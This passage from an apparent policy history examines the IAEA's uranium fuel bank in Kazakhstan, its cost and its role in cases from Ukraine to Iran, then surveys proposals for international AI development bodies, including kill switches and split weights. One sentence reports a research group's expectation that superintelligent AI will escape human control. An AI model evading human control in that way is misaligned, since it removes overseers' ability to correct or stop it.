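The customer's obligations continue long after the transaction. It may use the LEU only to make fuel for the power plant whose supply failed, and must keep it there unless the agency agrees to another location. It may not enrich the uranium further or pass it to another country without the agency's consent. The agency must also approve the conditions and facilities for storing or reprocessing the spent fuel, including the plutonium that forms in it and any plutonium later produced by reusing that plutonium. The customer must rule out any military use, follow the agency's safety standards and guard the material properly. If the customer breaks the agreement, the agency can report it to the UN Security Council.

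### The cost of one reload

Suppose a country needs 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 4.95% to refuel a large reactor. By the formulas at the start of this history, making that much LEU takes about 275 tonnes of natural uranium and 211,000 SWU, again with 0.25% tails. The bank would send 18 of the 42 cylinders it holds at that enrichment.

The price of uranium ore concentrate for immediate delivery was $89.78 a pound at the end of November 2026, according to the German market report *Uran-Langfristpreis auf Rekord, Uran-Aktien tief im Minus* (2026). American reactor operators paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, as reported in the American Nuclear Society's *Uranium prices steady as EIA releases annual market report*. At those prices, the replacement would cost:

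| Item | Quantity | Price | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 275 tonnes, or about 715,000 lb of concentrate | $89.78 per lb | $64 million |
| Enrichment | 211,000 SWU | $108.70 per SWU | $23 million |
| Total | | | $87 million |

The actual cost would probably be higher. The table leaves out the cost of converting the concentrate to hexafluoride, and its enrichment price is an average that includes deliveries under existing contracts, but the agency would have to sign a new one. The spot price of LEU at this enrichment was about €4,284 per kilogram at the end of 2024, according to the agency's accounts. At that price, the same 27 tonnes would cost €116 million.

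The agency originally paid about €21 million for this quantity. Charging the customer that price would have let the bank replace less than a fifth of the uranium, so the customer must pay the full cost of restocking. The rule also discourages countries from using the bank just to save money, which would undercut commercial suppliers. As a result, the bank protects a country from being refused fuel but not from high prices. A poor country would have to pay perhaps $100 million in advance, possibly while an embargo was hurting its economy.

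The payment does not guarantee that replacement uranium will arrive quickly either. If one supplier's embargo left several countries short, the agency would be trying to buy in the same strained market. The remaining 24 cylinders could still supply a second customer needing 27 tonnes at 4.95%, but a third would have to wait for new stock or accept a lower enrichment.

### From hexafluoride to fuel

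After paying, the country would own uranium hexafluoride in steel cylinders. A fuel plant would have to make it into fuel assemblies before the country's reactor could use it. If the reactor needs an enrichment other than 4.95% or 1.6%, the plant must also blend the two. The customer has to arrange and pay for all of this work, transport from Ulba, and insurance for the journey.

A country that lost its fuel supply would need to apply early. Kazakhstan gets three months' notice, unless it agrees to waive it. The French shipment took more than four weeks to reach the bank, and a journey in the other direction could take as long. Making the fuel assemblies takes months more. If the country applied soon after losing its supply, it might have fuel before its next refuelling. If it first spent a year trying to change its supplier's mind, it might have to shut its reactor down for a while.

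Fabrication could also expose the customer to the kind of political cutoff the bank was designed to protect against. For some reactors, only one or two companies make suitable fuel assemblies, and the company that cut off the enriched uranium may be one of them. Even a willing manufacturer would normally need its own government's permission to export the finished fuel. The government could still refuse, because the supply agreement binds only the agency and the customer.

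## What fuel banks and shared enrichment have achieved up to 2026

No country has yet taken fuel from the IAEA's bank in Kazakhstan. The Ulba plant, which stores the uranium, says nobody has asked for any since the bank opened in December 2019, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. In January 2026, *Безопасность, не вызывающая сомнений* (Вологодская, 2026), a Kazakh newspaper report, still listed 60 cylinders and 90 tonnes, the same amount suppliers delivered in 2019. Nobody has publicly reported a withdrawal from Russia's reserve at Angarsk either. A secret withdrawal would be hard to arrange because the IAEA has to approve the customer and briefly own the uranium.

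The Kazakh stock is at least ready to ship. The cylinders needed new certificates after five years, which used to mean taking each one away, emptying it, testing it with water and refilling it. Inspectors from an Austrian and a Bulgarian company instead used ultrasound, which reveals pores and cracks in the metal while the cylinder stays closed. They checked 24 cylinders in a week in 2023, and the other 36 passed the same test in 2024.

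### Insurance or irrelevance

A reserve may be useful even if nobody draws on it, because a supplier that knows its customer can get fuel elsewhere gains less from a cut-off and may not try one. The bank may also discourage governments from building enrichment plants. Ernest Moniz, a former US energy secretary, thinks a country will find it harder to justify paying so much for a plant when it can get the fuel anyway (Al Bayan's *بنك الوقود النووي في كازخستان*). Anton Khlopkov, who heads a Moscow research centre on energy and security, was more cautious, saying that the bank gives countries an incentive not to enrich uranium but does not guarantee that no new country will (Mehr News Agency's *ایجاد بانک اورانیوم توسط آژانس بین المللی انرژی اتمی*).

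The fuel bank may be irrelevant, because even before it existed, suppliers rarely cut off customers for political reasons and most countries with reactors were content to import their fuel.

Seven years without a political fuel cutoff are too few to show whether the bank deters such cutoffs. Suppose that, without any bank, an eligible country would lose its fuel for political reasons once every 20 years on average. The chance of seeing no such case in seven years would still be about 70%.

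Other evidence would be more informative. A supplier might threaten a customer and back down once the customer applied to the IAEA, and the agency's board would probably hear about it. Power companies that trusted the bank might keep smaller fuel stocks. A government that gave up enrichment might name the bank as one of its reasons, in public or in papers that historians later read. A country that lost its supplier would either turn to the bank or ignore it, and Ukraine has come closest to being in that situation.

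### What the war in Ukraine changed

When Russia invaded in February 2022, Ukraine had 15 reactors, all of Soviet design, and bought much of their fuel from Russia. It stopped buying Russian fuel, and that June the American company Westinghouse agreed to supply all of its fuel. Ukraine was already using Westinghouse fuel in some of its larger reactors, and in 2023 it loaded the first Westinghouse fuel assemblies made for its smaller ones.

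The IAEA's bank played no part in this, and could not have solved the hardest problem, which was getting fuel assemblies that fitted Ukraine's reactors. Several Western companies could sell Ukraine enriched uranium, but very few could make those assemblies. Ukraine managed because it had spent years developing a second manufacturer before it needed one. It also had rich allies with a strong reason to help, so a more isolated country might have needed the bank more. Still, the case suggests that a country whose supplier turns hostile may need a second maker of fuel assemblies more than a stock of uranium hexafluoride.

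Ukraine's 10% share in the enrichment centre at Angarsk gave it no protection when Russia invaded, because Russia hosts and controls the centre. Iran's earlier dispute with France over its share in Eurodif had shown the same weakness, though France had not invaded Iran.

Elsewhere, it was mostly customers who wanted to end the trade. The United States had been getting about a quarter of its enrichment from Russia. In 2024 it banned imports of Russian enriched uranium, with waivers possible until the end of 2027, and Russia responded in November 2024 with temporary limits on sales to the United States. Five European Union countries run Soviet-designed reactors, and several of them signed contracts with Westinghouse or France's Framatome while continuing to use Russian fuel. A fuel bank does little in such cases, because a country that boycotts its supplier has not been cut off in the sense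 the rules intend. The United States also could not qualify for the IAEA's bank, because as a nuclear-weapon state it has no comprehensive safeguards agreement.

The war also helped push up prices, as did renewed interest in nuclear power. This is partly why restocking the bank would now cost so much more than the agency first paid.

The route out of Kazakhstan looks less certain than it did before the war in Ukraine. The agency's transit agreements with Russia and China both predate the war. A shipment through St Petersburg would now need a shipping line and an insurer willing to deal with a Russian port, and a customer that supports Ukraine might not want its fuel to pass through Russia. Kazatomprom already sends some of its uranium across the Caspian Sea and through Azerbaijan and Georgia. The bank's fuel could go the same way if those countries agreed, but nobody has tried it.

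Countries that support Ukraine would no longer rely on Russia's own fuel reserve at Angarsk. But a government that fears American sanctions might now find a Russian promise of fuel more believable than a Western one.

### The United Arab Emirates and Brazil

In 2009 the United Arab Emirates promised not to enrich uranium or reprocess spent fuel, and successive American governments have promoted that promise as the "gold standard" for the region. The IAEA's fuel bank cannot have been the main reason for the promise, because the agency's board did not approve the bank until almost two years later.

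The Emirates did value assured supply, but in the form of long-term arrangements with reliable suppliers. In a 2008 policy paper, the government said it would obtain its fuel this way and forgo enrichment. It wanted reactors quickly and had no nuclear industry to protect, so it valued American cooperation more than an enrichment plant.

The Emirates' promise also depends on what its neighbours get, because the agreement lets it ask for new talks if the United States gives another Middle Eastern country better terms. A fuel guarantee would not resolve a grievance about unequal treatment.

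Brazil chose to enrich its own uranium, at first partly because it worried about supply. In 1974 the United States made Brazil's reactor orders, among others, conditional, which strengthened the case for buying a complete fuel cycle from West Germany the next year. But the centrifuges Brazil uses today came from a separate programme that its navy started in secret in 1979, partly to fuel a submarine. The civil enrichment plant at Resende opened in May 2006, four months before Sam Nunn announced the offer that led to the IAEA's fuel bank.

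By then a promise of foreign fuel could hardly have changed Brazil's decision. Brazil had already paid for the technology, had its own uranium and took pride in mastering a process that few countries had. Its navy also needed fuel that the bank will never provide, because the bank's customers must rule out any military use. The Resende plant still supplies only part of the enrichment that Brazil's two power reactors need, so Brazil kept importing the rest while expanding the plant. It could have relied on imports alone if it had wanted only cheap and reliable fuel.

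### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia is the clearest recent case of a country that wants the option to enrich uranium even though it could buy all the fuel it needs. Although it has no power reactors yet, its talks with the United States stalled for years, partly because it insisted on keeping that option, as the Arms Control Association recounts. The two governments signed an agreement on 22 July 2026, according to the US Department of Energy's *United States and Saudi Arabia Reach Historic Nuclear Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

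The US-Saudi nuclear deal does not authorise enrichment now but leaves a way to approve it later, although President Trump says the deal does not allow it. The two countries will first spend two years studying whether a plant would be commercially viable. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy's *What a potential US-Saudi nuclear agreement could mean*, enrichment would stay below 5%, but a second study could raise the limit to 19.9%. Enriching uranium to that level takes about nine-tenths of the enrichment work needed for a bomb. Two side letters remain classified, and they probably contain more about the terms for enrichment, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026).

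The plant would be a new kind of shared enrichment. Nuclear Engineering International's *US greenlights Saudi nuclear deal* predicts a "black box", in which an American consortium would own, guard and run the centrifuges on Saudi soil. The owners would keep the know-how, as France did in Eurodif, but the plant would be on the customer's territory. This makes the customer less afraid of a cut-off, but other countries more afraid that it will seize the plant. After a seizure, American staff could leave and the sealed machines might be hard to maintain, but any enriched uranium would remain. The agreement does not require the Additional Protocol, and the bilateral inspections that replace it appear to cover only sites where the two countries work together. A secret plant elsewhere could finish the enrichment quickly using 19.9% uranium taken from the declared plant.

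Saudi Arabia's official reason for wanting to enrich uranium is to fuel reactors, and it says it has the same right to enrich as any other NPT member. A CNN report, summarised by the Thai news site MGR Online, lists broader aims, including developing the kingdom's own uranium, saving crude oil for export and powering industry and desalination. Most of these aims require reactors but not a domestic enrichment plant. A plant would add value to the kingdom's uranium, but Saudi Arabia could also have it enriched abroad, as many countries do.

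The security motive is at least as well documented. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman has said that Saudi Arabia would seek a bomb if Iran got one, and the Trump administration acknowledged these "concerning public statements" when it wrote to Congress (The Pulse of NH's *Democrats propose bill to strike down controversial Saudi nuclear deal*). In 2025 Saudi Arabia signed a defence pact with Pakistan, whose defence minister then said that Pakistan's nuclear programme would be available to Saudi Arabia if needed (The Independent's *Experts warn Saudi Arabia may have uranium enrichment under proposed deal*). This doesn't prove that Saudi Arabia wants centrifuges for weapons, but it makes it unlikely that 90 tonnes of LEU in Kazakhstan would persuade it to give up enrichment.

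Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the deal by saying that Saudi Arabia could otherwise have turned to China or Russia. Competition among suppliers makes a cut-off less dangerous, because customers can buy elsewhere, and makes it harder for any one supplier to insist that they give up enrichment. The Emirates accepted that condition before the IAEA's bank existed, and Saudi Arabia avoided it after the bank had been open for six years. Two countries are a small sample, but both could buy fuel freely, and they differed in their bargaining power and in the threat from Iran at the time.

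WPXI's *Trump's Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces a key Senate vote* reports that the deal will take effect after 14 December 2026 unless both houses of Congress vote to stop it. The Senate may vote days before the deadline, but Jewish Insider's *Sen. Kennedy says he'll oppose Saudi nuclear deal* (2026) reports that no House vote is expected. Trump could still delay the deal, since he has insisted that Saudi Arabia first establish relations with Israel.

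### Iran and the regional consortium

Mediators and suppliers have offered Iran assured fuel more often than any other country. Kazakhstan hosted rounds of the nuclear talks in 2013. President Nursultan Nazarbayev recalled in 2015 that his country had repeatedly suggested Iran could get fuel from the future IAEA bank, according to Kazpravda.kz's *Назарбаев прокомментировал соглашение о создании Банка ядерного топлива*. Iran did not accept the bank as a substitute for its own enrichment, and the 2015 nuclear deal let it go on enriching to 3.67%. This was not a fair test of the bank, which had no uranium at the time and would have excluded Iran because of its open safeguards case. But Iran had also kept enriching while Russia supplied fuel for its only power reactor.

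The idea of a shared enrichment plant returned in the spring of 2025. Iranian negotiators suggested a joint venture with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, with the plant in Iran, according to press reports at the time. An American proposal at the end of May also included a regional consortium, but with the plant outside Iran. Iran could have continued some low-level enrichment while its partners built the plant, but would then have had to stop enriching on its own soil. Iranian officials said they could accept a consortium only if it enriched in Iran. Negotiators also discussed putting the plant on an island in the Gulf. Israel attacked Iran on 13 June, two days before the next round of talks, and the parties did not settle the ownership shares or the site.

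Location mattered more than ownership because each side feared losing control of the plant. Iran could expel its partners from a plant on its own soil and keep the machines, while a plant abroad would again make Iran a shareholder dependent on the host country, as it had been in Eurodif. Sealed centrifuges would not have helped much, since Iran already knows how to build its own. Foreign staff would have made cheating easier to spot, but only while Iran let them stay. A consortium could have given warning of a violation, much as the planners of 1946 intended for their Authority, but Washington wanted Iran to have no enrichment plant.

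On 28 February 2026, Israel and the United States went to war with Iran. A ceasefire followed in April and a memorandum of understanding in June. Ynet's *US-Iran talks narrowed to four nuclear issues before attacks* (2026) listed four nuclear questions as still open that month, none of them about the supply of reactor fuel: limits on enrichment, the uranium stockpile, the dismantling of key sites and snap inspections.

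### Why the bank could not take Iran's uranium

The stockpile unexpectedly brought the Kazakh bank into the talks. In late May, President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev told the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, that Kazakhstan was open to storing Iran's uranium enriched to 60% if the United States and Iran reached a deal. Grossi told the Financial Times about this, according to Vestnik Kavkaza's *Kazakhstan ready to store Irans enriched uranium*.

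Kazakhstan could not simply have put the material in the bank. Al Bayan reports that specialists warned the bank has no legal basis for holding HEU, and that storing it would require a separate legal framework, a dedicated facility and new money. Storing it there would also create security and safety risks. The 440.9 kg that the IAEA last measured contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten times the "significant quantity" for one bomb. IAEA guidance puts HEU containing 5 kg or more of uranium-235 in the strictest of its three protection categories, and reactor-grade LEU in the lowest. The bank's cylinders are designed for uranium enriched to no more than 5%, because a cylinder that size filled with 60% material could start an accidental chain reaction.

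Diluting the uranium first would remove most of these dangers. Diluted to 4.95% with natural uranium, Iran's whole stockpile would make about 6.2 tonnes of LEU, less than a quarter of one refuelling for a large reactor. This would fill about four of the bank's cylinders, but the bank's store is already full with 60, so the LEU would have to be stored elsewhere.

Ownership would be harder to settle than storage. The IAEA owns everything in the bank, but Iran regards the stockpile as its own property. Negotiators would have to agree on when Iran could take its uranium back, and plans for an international plutonium store failed over the same question. The United States would gain little from the transfer if Iran could reclaim the uranium whenever a deal broke down, but Iran would lose its main bargaining chip if it could not.

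### The talks since June

The June memorandum allowed 60 days to reach a lasting settlement, but Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said fighting resumed within 15 days. The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) attributes the collapse to the dispute over the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil used to pass.

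Both governments have since moved back and forth on enrichment. In April the White House called its opposition to enrichment in Iran a "red line", but in May Trump was reportedly willing to accept a 20-year suspension. In September Iran reportedly offered to dilute its 60% uranium and transfer it to a third party (Harisi 2026, *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock*). On 9 November, *Trump reportedly agrees to allow uranium enrichment in Iran* (Weiss 2026) cited a report by the Saudi channel Al Arabiya that Washington would now let Iran enrich to 3.67% at home. Iran would dilute the stockpile, perhaps with another country's help, and let inspectors return in exchange for $6 billion to $9 billion of its frozen money.

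That report may have been premature. Two days later Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said the country "will not remove a single atom of enriched nuclear material" (RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country* (2026)). He also denied that talks were taking place. By 21 November Al Arabiya itself was reporting that Washington wanted written guarantees that Iran would eliminate the stockpile and not resume enrichment, according to Hindustan Times' *US-Iran nuclear talks hit deadlock over enriched uranium stockpile, military escalation feared*.

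Araghchi has left some room for compromise. JNS's *Iran’s top diplomat sets ‘red lines’ on uranium stockpile* reported that he told an Iranian newspaper "a formula can be found" for the stockpile as long as it stays in the country. Diluting it inside Iran would meet that condition and eliminate the HEU. But Iran could use its centrifuges to enrich the uranium again, and inspectors would first have to find the material, which they have not been able to verify since June 2025. Araghchi mainly wanted assurance that the war would not resume two months after an agreement, which no supplier of reactor fuel can give.

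In early December an American official told Axios that the United States and Iran were holding no direct or serious talks, according to Lebanon24's *رغم جهود الوسطاء... لا محادثات جدية مع إيران*. Iran wants the United States to lift sanctions and end its naval blockade before talks begin. Washington refuses to make concessions just to start talks, and Trump has said he will not decide what to do next before the new year.

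## Proposals for international bodies that would build or hold advanced AI

Since 2023, researchers have proposed several international bodies that would build or hold advanced AI models for more than one country. No government has set one up. The proposals differ mainly in what the body would own and which countries it would serve. Several borrow openly from the nuclear schemes.

*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) outlined an early proposal for such a body, the Frontier AI Collaborative. The paper's writers came from universities and AI companies, including Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The Collaborative would be a partnership of governments and companies that would buy access to frontier models, or pay for new ones, and supply them to countries that the market serves badly. The paper names two nuclear precedents, the IAEA's fuel bank and the Atomic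 Development Authority proposed in 1946. It also cites Gavi, which negotiates bulk vaccine contracts for poor countries.

One purpose of the Collaborative was economic development, because a private developer may neglect some languages, charge more than poor countries can pay, or restrict access so tightly that outsiders cannot adapt the model to local needs. More speculatively, Ho and colleagues thought that the Collaborative could offer access to reward countries for accepting rules, such as limits on military AI. The Collaborative could also use its models defensively, for example to fix security flaws in critical infrastructure.

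Ho and colleagues saw two serious obstacles to the Collaborative. First, many people would gain little from a model because they lack the internet connections, training and local businesses to make use of it, so the money might do more good in other kinds of development aid. Second, a model that can find security flaws for a defender can also find them for an attacker, and wide distribution gives thieves more chances to copy it. The Collaborative might therefore have to exclude countries likely to use AI aggressively, or admit only those that had accepted international rules. Ho and colleagues did not propose voting rules, and they thought it was unclear whether the project would be viable as a holder of powerful AI.

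### American-led projects

Later authors were more specific about who would be in charge. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed a partnership between the US government, allied democracies and the leading AI and chip companies. The allies might include Britain, some EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia. The partners would jointly pay for a huge computing cluster and train frontier models on it. Belfield compared this to the F-35 fighter programme, which the United States leads and its allies help to fund. He admitted that the programme is notorious for delays and overspending.

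Belfield expects the United States to make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would probably have no vote but could leave if they were unhappy. He considers unanimity, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks each would risk deadlock or let the allies outvote the United States. The cluster would be in the United States, guarded by American security agencies.

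The partnership could offer members' citizens and companies hosted access to its models, or it could transfer the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which would adapt the model and serve local users. Belfield likens the second method to a central enrichment plant that ships LEU to power stations, and says it resembles Eisenhower's original idea of a nuclear bank. An international AI agency would inspect the licence holders to check that nobody had copied the weights or retrained the model for dangerous uses. A country with its own copy and its own chips could keep running the model after a dispute with the United States, although it would get no new models.

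The partnership would have power over other developers because manufacturers would sell it their most advanced chips first, and perhaps exclusively. A company that stayed out could train only smaller models. Belfield would exclude China because of the risk of espionage, but would share some information with China and perhaps allow inspections. He leaves open what poorer countries outside the alliance would get.

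The philosopher William MacAskill proposes giving the allies more formal power in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. MacAskill calls the note a work in progress and expects many of its details to be wrong. He bases the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that governments created to run communications satellites. The nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The first five already share intelligence, and the other four are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is also essential to chipmaking, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join later.

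Votes would be based on investment. The United States would hold 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would together hold 15%. Countries that stayed outside but behaved well would share 10%, and the project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other governments, companies and individuals. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The United States could block any major decision, because all the other shareholders together would have only 48% of the votes. It would need the support of at least five of the other eight founders to pass one.

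The second condition, the count of founders, protects the allies better than the weighted vote does. Companies may buy shares but may not vote with them. If companies bought the whole 23% and the project counted only the remaining shares, the United States would have 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over the two-thirds it needs. The draft treaty at the end of Forethought's note requires only the two-thirds vote, so under that text the allies could lose their say over major decisions.

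The founders would also share physical control. Half the computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries, and the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches. If the technology allows, the project would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, so that decrypting them would require two-thirds of the founders. MacAskill wants these measures in case the United States tries to seize the project after AGI is built. Splitting the weights protects a stored copy better than a model in use, because computers normally have to decrypt a model to run it. The kill switches would have to protect a model in use, but a government planning a seizure might disable them first.

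Non-member countries that agreed not to train frontier models would be in "good standing". They would get cheap but restricted hosted access, 10% of the profits, and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty. Half of that 10% would be split equally between countries and half according to population. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade. Deciding who is in good standing counts as a major decision, so the United States could deny any country that status.

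Members would also need the project's permission to train a model using more than 10²⁷ operations, the basic calculations in AI training. A fixed limit would weaken quickly. One estimate of past progress suggests that better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a developer could match a 10²⁷-operation model after two years with about a ninth of the computation. MacAskill would let the project change the limit over time.

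### A project without the United States and China

Belfield mentions that the allies could threaten to build their own joint project, which he considers very much their second choice. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) recommends a joint project as the first choice for "bridge powers", countries that have AI researchers, data and computers, but not enough to keep up with the frontier alone. Such a country's economy and armed forces may fall behind if it avoids foreign models, but if it relies on American or Chinese ones, the supplier can restrict the service, copy sensitive data or hold back the best versions.

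The blueprint proposes sharing the cost of training, which is roughly the same however many people later use the model. It projects that a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the computing cluster will cost $20.6 billion. *CERN for AI*, a separate European proposal from the International Center for Future Generations, proposes a budget of €30 billion to €35 billion over three years. By the blueprint's projections, this would buy one leading cluster and leave some money for research.

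The bridge powers start far behind the United States in computing power. In October 2025, the G7 countries other than the United States had computing clusters equal to 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, compared with 1,079,000 for the United States, according to the figures Abecassis and colleagues use. The European Union plans five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 chips each by 2027. The blueprint assumes the bridge powers will not match American spending, so it proposes that they bet on better methods and on reliability. Its reasoning is that high-value industries want control over their AI tools and confidence in them before using them widely.

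The claim about talent is weaker than it sounds. The blueprint counts 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from, or working in, countries other than the United States and China. That includes people who grew up in Europe, Canada or India and built their careers at American companies. Some might return for a good salary and an ambitious public project, but the count doesn't show how many.

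The blueprint also leaves the hardest political choices to the founders. It proposes no voting rule, though it calls for quick decisions and management free from daily government interference. Founders would decide whether to license the models, run them centrally or release them openly. Other countries could join as research partners with fewer rights. The plan would not stop outsiders from building their own models, so it needs no enforcement against them, but it also does little to slow an AI race.

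The partnership's greatest weakness is its supply of chips. It could own its data centres and models and still depend on American companies for hardware, as the blueprint acknowledges. An American export ban would leave existing models running but could stop the partnership from training competitive new ones.

Governments have taken only small steps in this direction. In April 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, agreed to explore collaborating on frontier models, according to the AI Governance Tracker. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Finland Joint Statement on Sovereign Technology and AI Cooperation* (2026) adds that ministers intend to work more closely on AI and high-performance computing. Neither the agreement nor the statement commits the two countries to building a model together.

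### Stopping instead of sharing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that expects superintelligent AI to escape human control, rejects joint development for now. Its researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would halt the most dangerous work, potentially for decades, and let people go on using existing AI. (David Abecassis, who worked on the treaty, is not the Adrien Abecassis of the blueprint.)

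The United States and China would lead the agreement through an Executive Council, which could later admit other powerful states. They would try to bring in nearly every country, because a single country outside the agreement could continue the work. The treaty would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, one-thousandth of MacAskill's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. The ban would prevent anyone from retraining even some openly available models from 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations.

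The body would monitor chips instead of holding models. Anyone with more computing power than 16 H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. The treaty would also restrict research into better training methods, which could let developers keep advancing with less computation. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think the halt would fail without it. Governments would use interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence work to check on the relatively few people with the skills to do such research.

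Countries outside the treaty would face export controls on chips, then sanctions, and finally action to disrupt a project that seemed to be heading for superintelligence. The draft does not rule out force. A globally monitored development project appears only at the end, as one possible condition for lifting the halt.

Leaving present uses of AI unrestricted is a large concession, and it was easier to make when models could do little of the work of AI research. Scher and colleagues warn that once developers have trained a model that can substantially automate this research, governments would have to control how people use it as well as what developers train. The treaty would therefore have to be more intrusive the longer governments wait.

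The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, a campaign by non-governmental organisations, also wants a global treaty led by the United States and China. It is named after the American proposal in the 1946 negotiations, where the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on who should give up what first. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is meant to avoid that dispute by starting with openness and confidence-building and adding more demanding steps later.

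| Proposal | Members | Voting | Custody of weights | Outsiders | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Collaborative | Governments and companies | Left open | Tight limits on moving weights | Poorly served countries get access; aggressive ones may not | Loss of access |
| Belfield's allied partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | The United States decides after consulting | An American cluster, perhaps with licensed copies abroad | China excluded; terms for others left open | Control of chip sales |
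| MacAskill's project | Nine founders, then others | By investment, with 52% for the United States | Encrypted parts shared among the founders | Access and profits for countries in good standing | Training limits and exclusion from AI trade |
| Bridge-power blueprint | Countries other than the United States and China | Left to the founders | Left to the founders | Possible research partners | None against outsiders |
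| Draft treaty to halt superintelligence | The United States and China, then nearly all countries | An Executive Council, at first of two | No shared models; inspectors monitor chips | Pressure to join | Inspections, sanctions and disruption |

### What a "CERN for AI" might be worth

Supporters often call a joint project a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that European governments fund together. The researcher Gary Marcus first suggested the idea publicly in 2017, according to GCSP, a security policy centre in Geneva. The phrase now covers very different plans. The European proposal would make trustworthy AI its core mission, whereas Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge the leading developers' efforts into one highly secure project. Belfield points out that CERN is a poor model for a project like Brundage's, because CERN's physics has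 little military use and rival powers can safely take part.

RAND's *Assessing the Value of a CERN-Like Multinational Research Organization for AI* (2025) sorted these proposals into five concepts and suggested testing each with Porter's five forces, a tool that businesses use to judge whether a market is worth entering. The five forces are existing rivals, possible newcomers, substitutes, and the bargaining power of suppliers and of customers.

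The bridge-power blueprint does poorly on the test. The partnership it proposes would face suppliers with strong bargaining power, because few companies can provide advanced chips, and rivals that can outspend it and are competing for the same researchers. Open models are also a cheap substitute, since anyone can download their weights, and the blueprint itself reports that some trail the best closed models by only three months in certain abilities. It counters that licences can forbid military use and that governments may stop the release of more dangerous models. If so, the partnership is worth most as insurance against losing access, and members should be willing to pay for a model somewhat worse than the best one on sale.

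An American-led project would have less trouble with suppliers and rivals, since it would include most of both. Its difficulty is with customers, because allies would pay for a product whose terms one member sets. Companies would also have to give up independent work on frontier AI. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. He put the allied project first on five of them, including legitimacy and safety, and last on feasibility. These are his own judgements, but they suggest that the partnership's advantages depend on the same cooperation that makes it hard to set up.

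### The leaders' call of September 2026

Governments have asked for something closer to an inspectorate. On 21 September 2026, Stubb and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched an appeal with 20 other leaders and ministers. In *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), they ask companies to accept mandatory testing, with independent evaluators, before releasing a model. They ask governments to coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of ability.

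*Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (Anews, 2026) reported that Støre compared this institution to the IAEA. The comparison is with the agency's inspectors, not its fuel bank. The call says that tighter oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, but it offers countries expertise and trusted evaluation rather than a model to use. It does not propose that the institution own models, chips or data centres.

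The signatories included four of MacAskill's nine proposed founders: Australia, Canada, Germany and the Netherlands. Kazakhstan, which hosts the IAEA's fuel bank, also signed. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) noted that the United States, China, Britain and France were not among the signatories at the launch. The call is not binding and does not define the thresholds.

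Leaders from 31 countries joined an online follow-up meeting in October, and experts were then to study possible international mechanisms, according to Cotidianul's *Ministrul Dan Neculăescu*. At a summit in Barbados in November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight (Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*). French President Emmanuel Macron promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security there. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reported that 18 heads of state and government had signed it, and that Macron wanted companies to have to accept its principles before they could sell in a market. None of these steps would create a shared developer or a reserve of models.

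Some people who want an inspectorate think joint development gets in its way. *A CERN for AI is a distraction push for an IAEA instead*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that political agreement has to come first and that technical work can develop within it, as happened with the treaties protecting the ozone layer. It supports a joint project if the leading companies credibly agree to pause and join it. MacAskill would reply that a sudden change in politics could make such a project possible, so somebody should have a design ready. Preparing a design costs little, and far less than building a second-rate public developer while companies race ahead.

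### Power, leaks and delay

A single project with the world's strongest AI would be an obvious target for a would-be dictator. Belfield answers that frontier development is already very concentrated. In 2024, only four or five large companies and the developers tied to them could afford it, and his partnership might reduce four projects to one. MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies would be safer than a purely American government project because several of its members would insist on checks against one another. That seems right, but it is a weaker reason to prefer a coalition to several regulated companies, none of which has a monopoly. MacAskill lists concentrated power among his main doubts.

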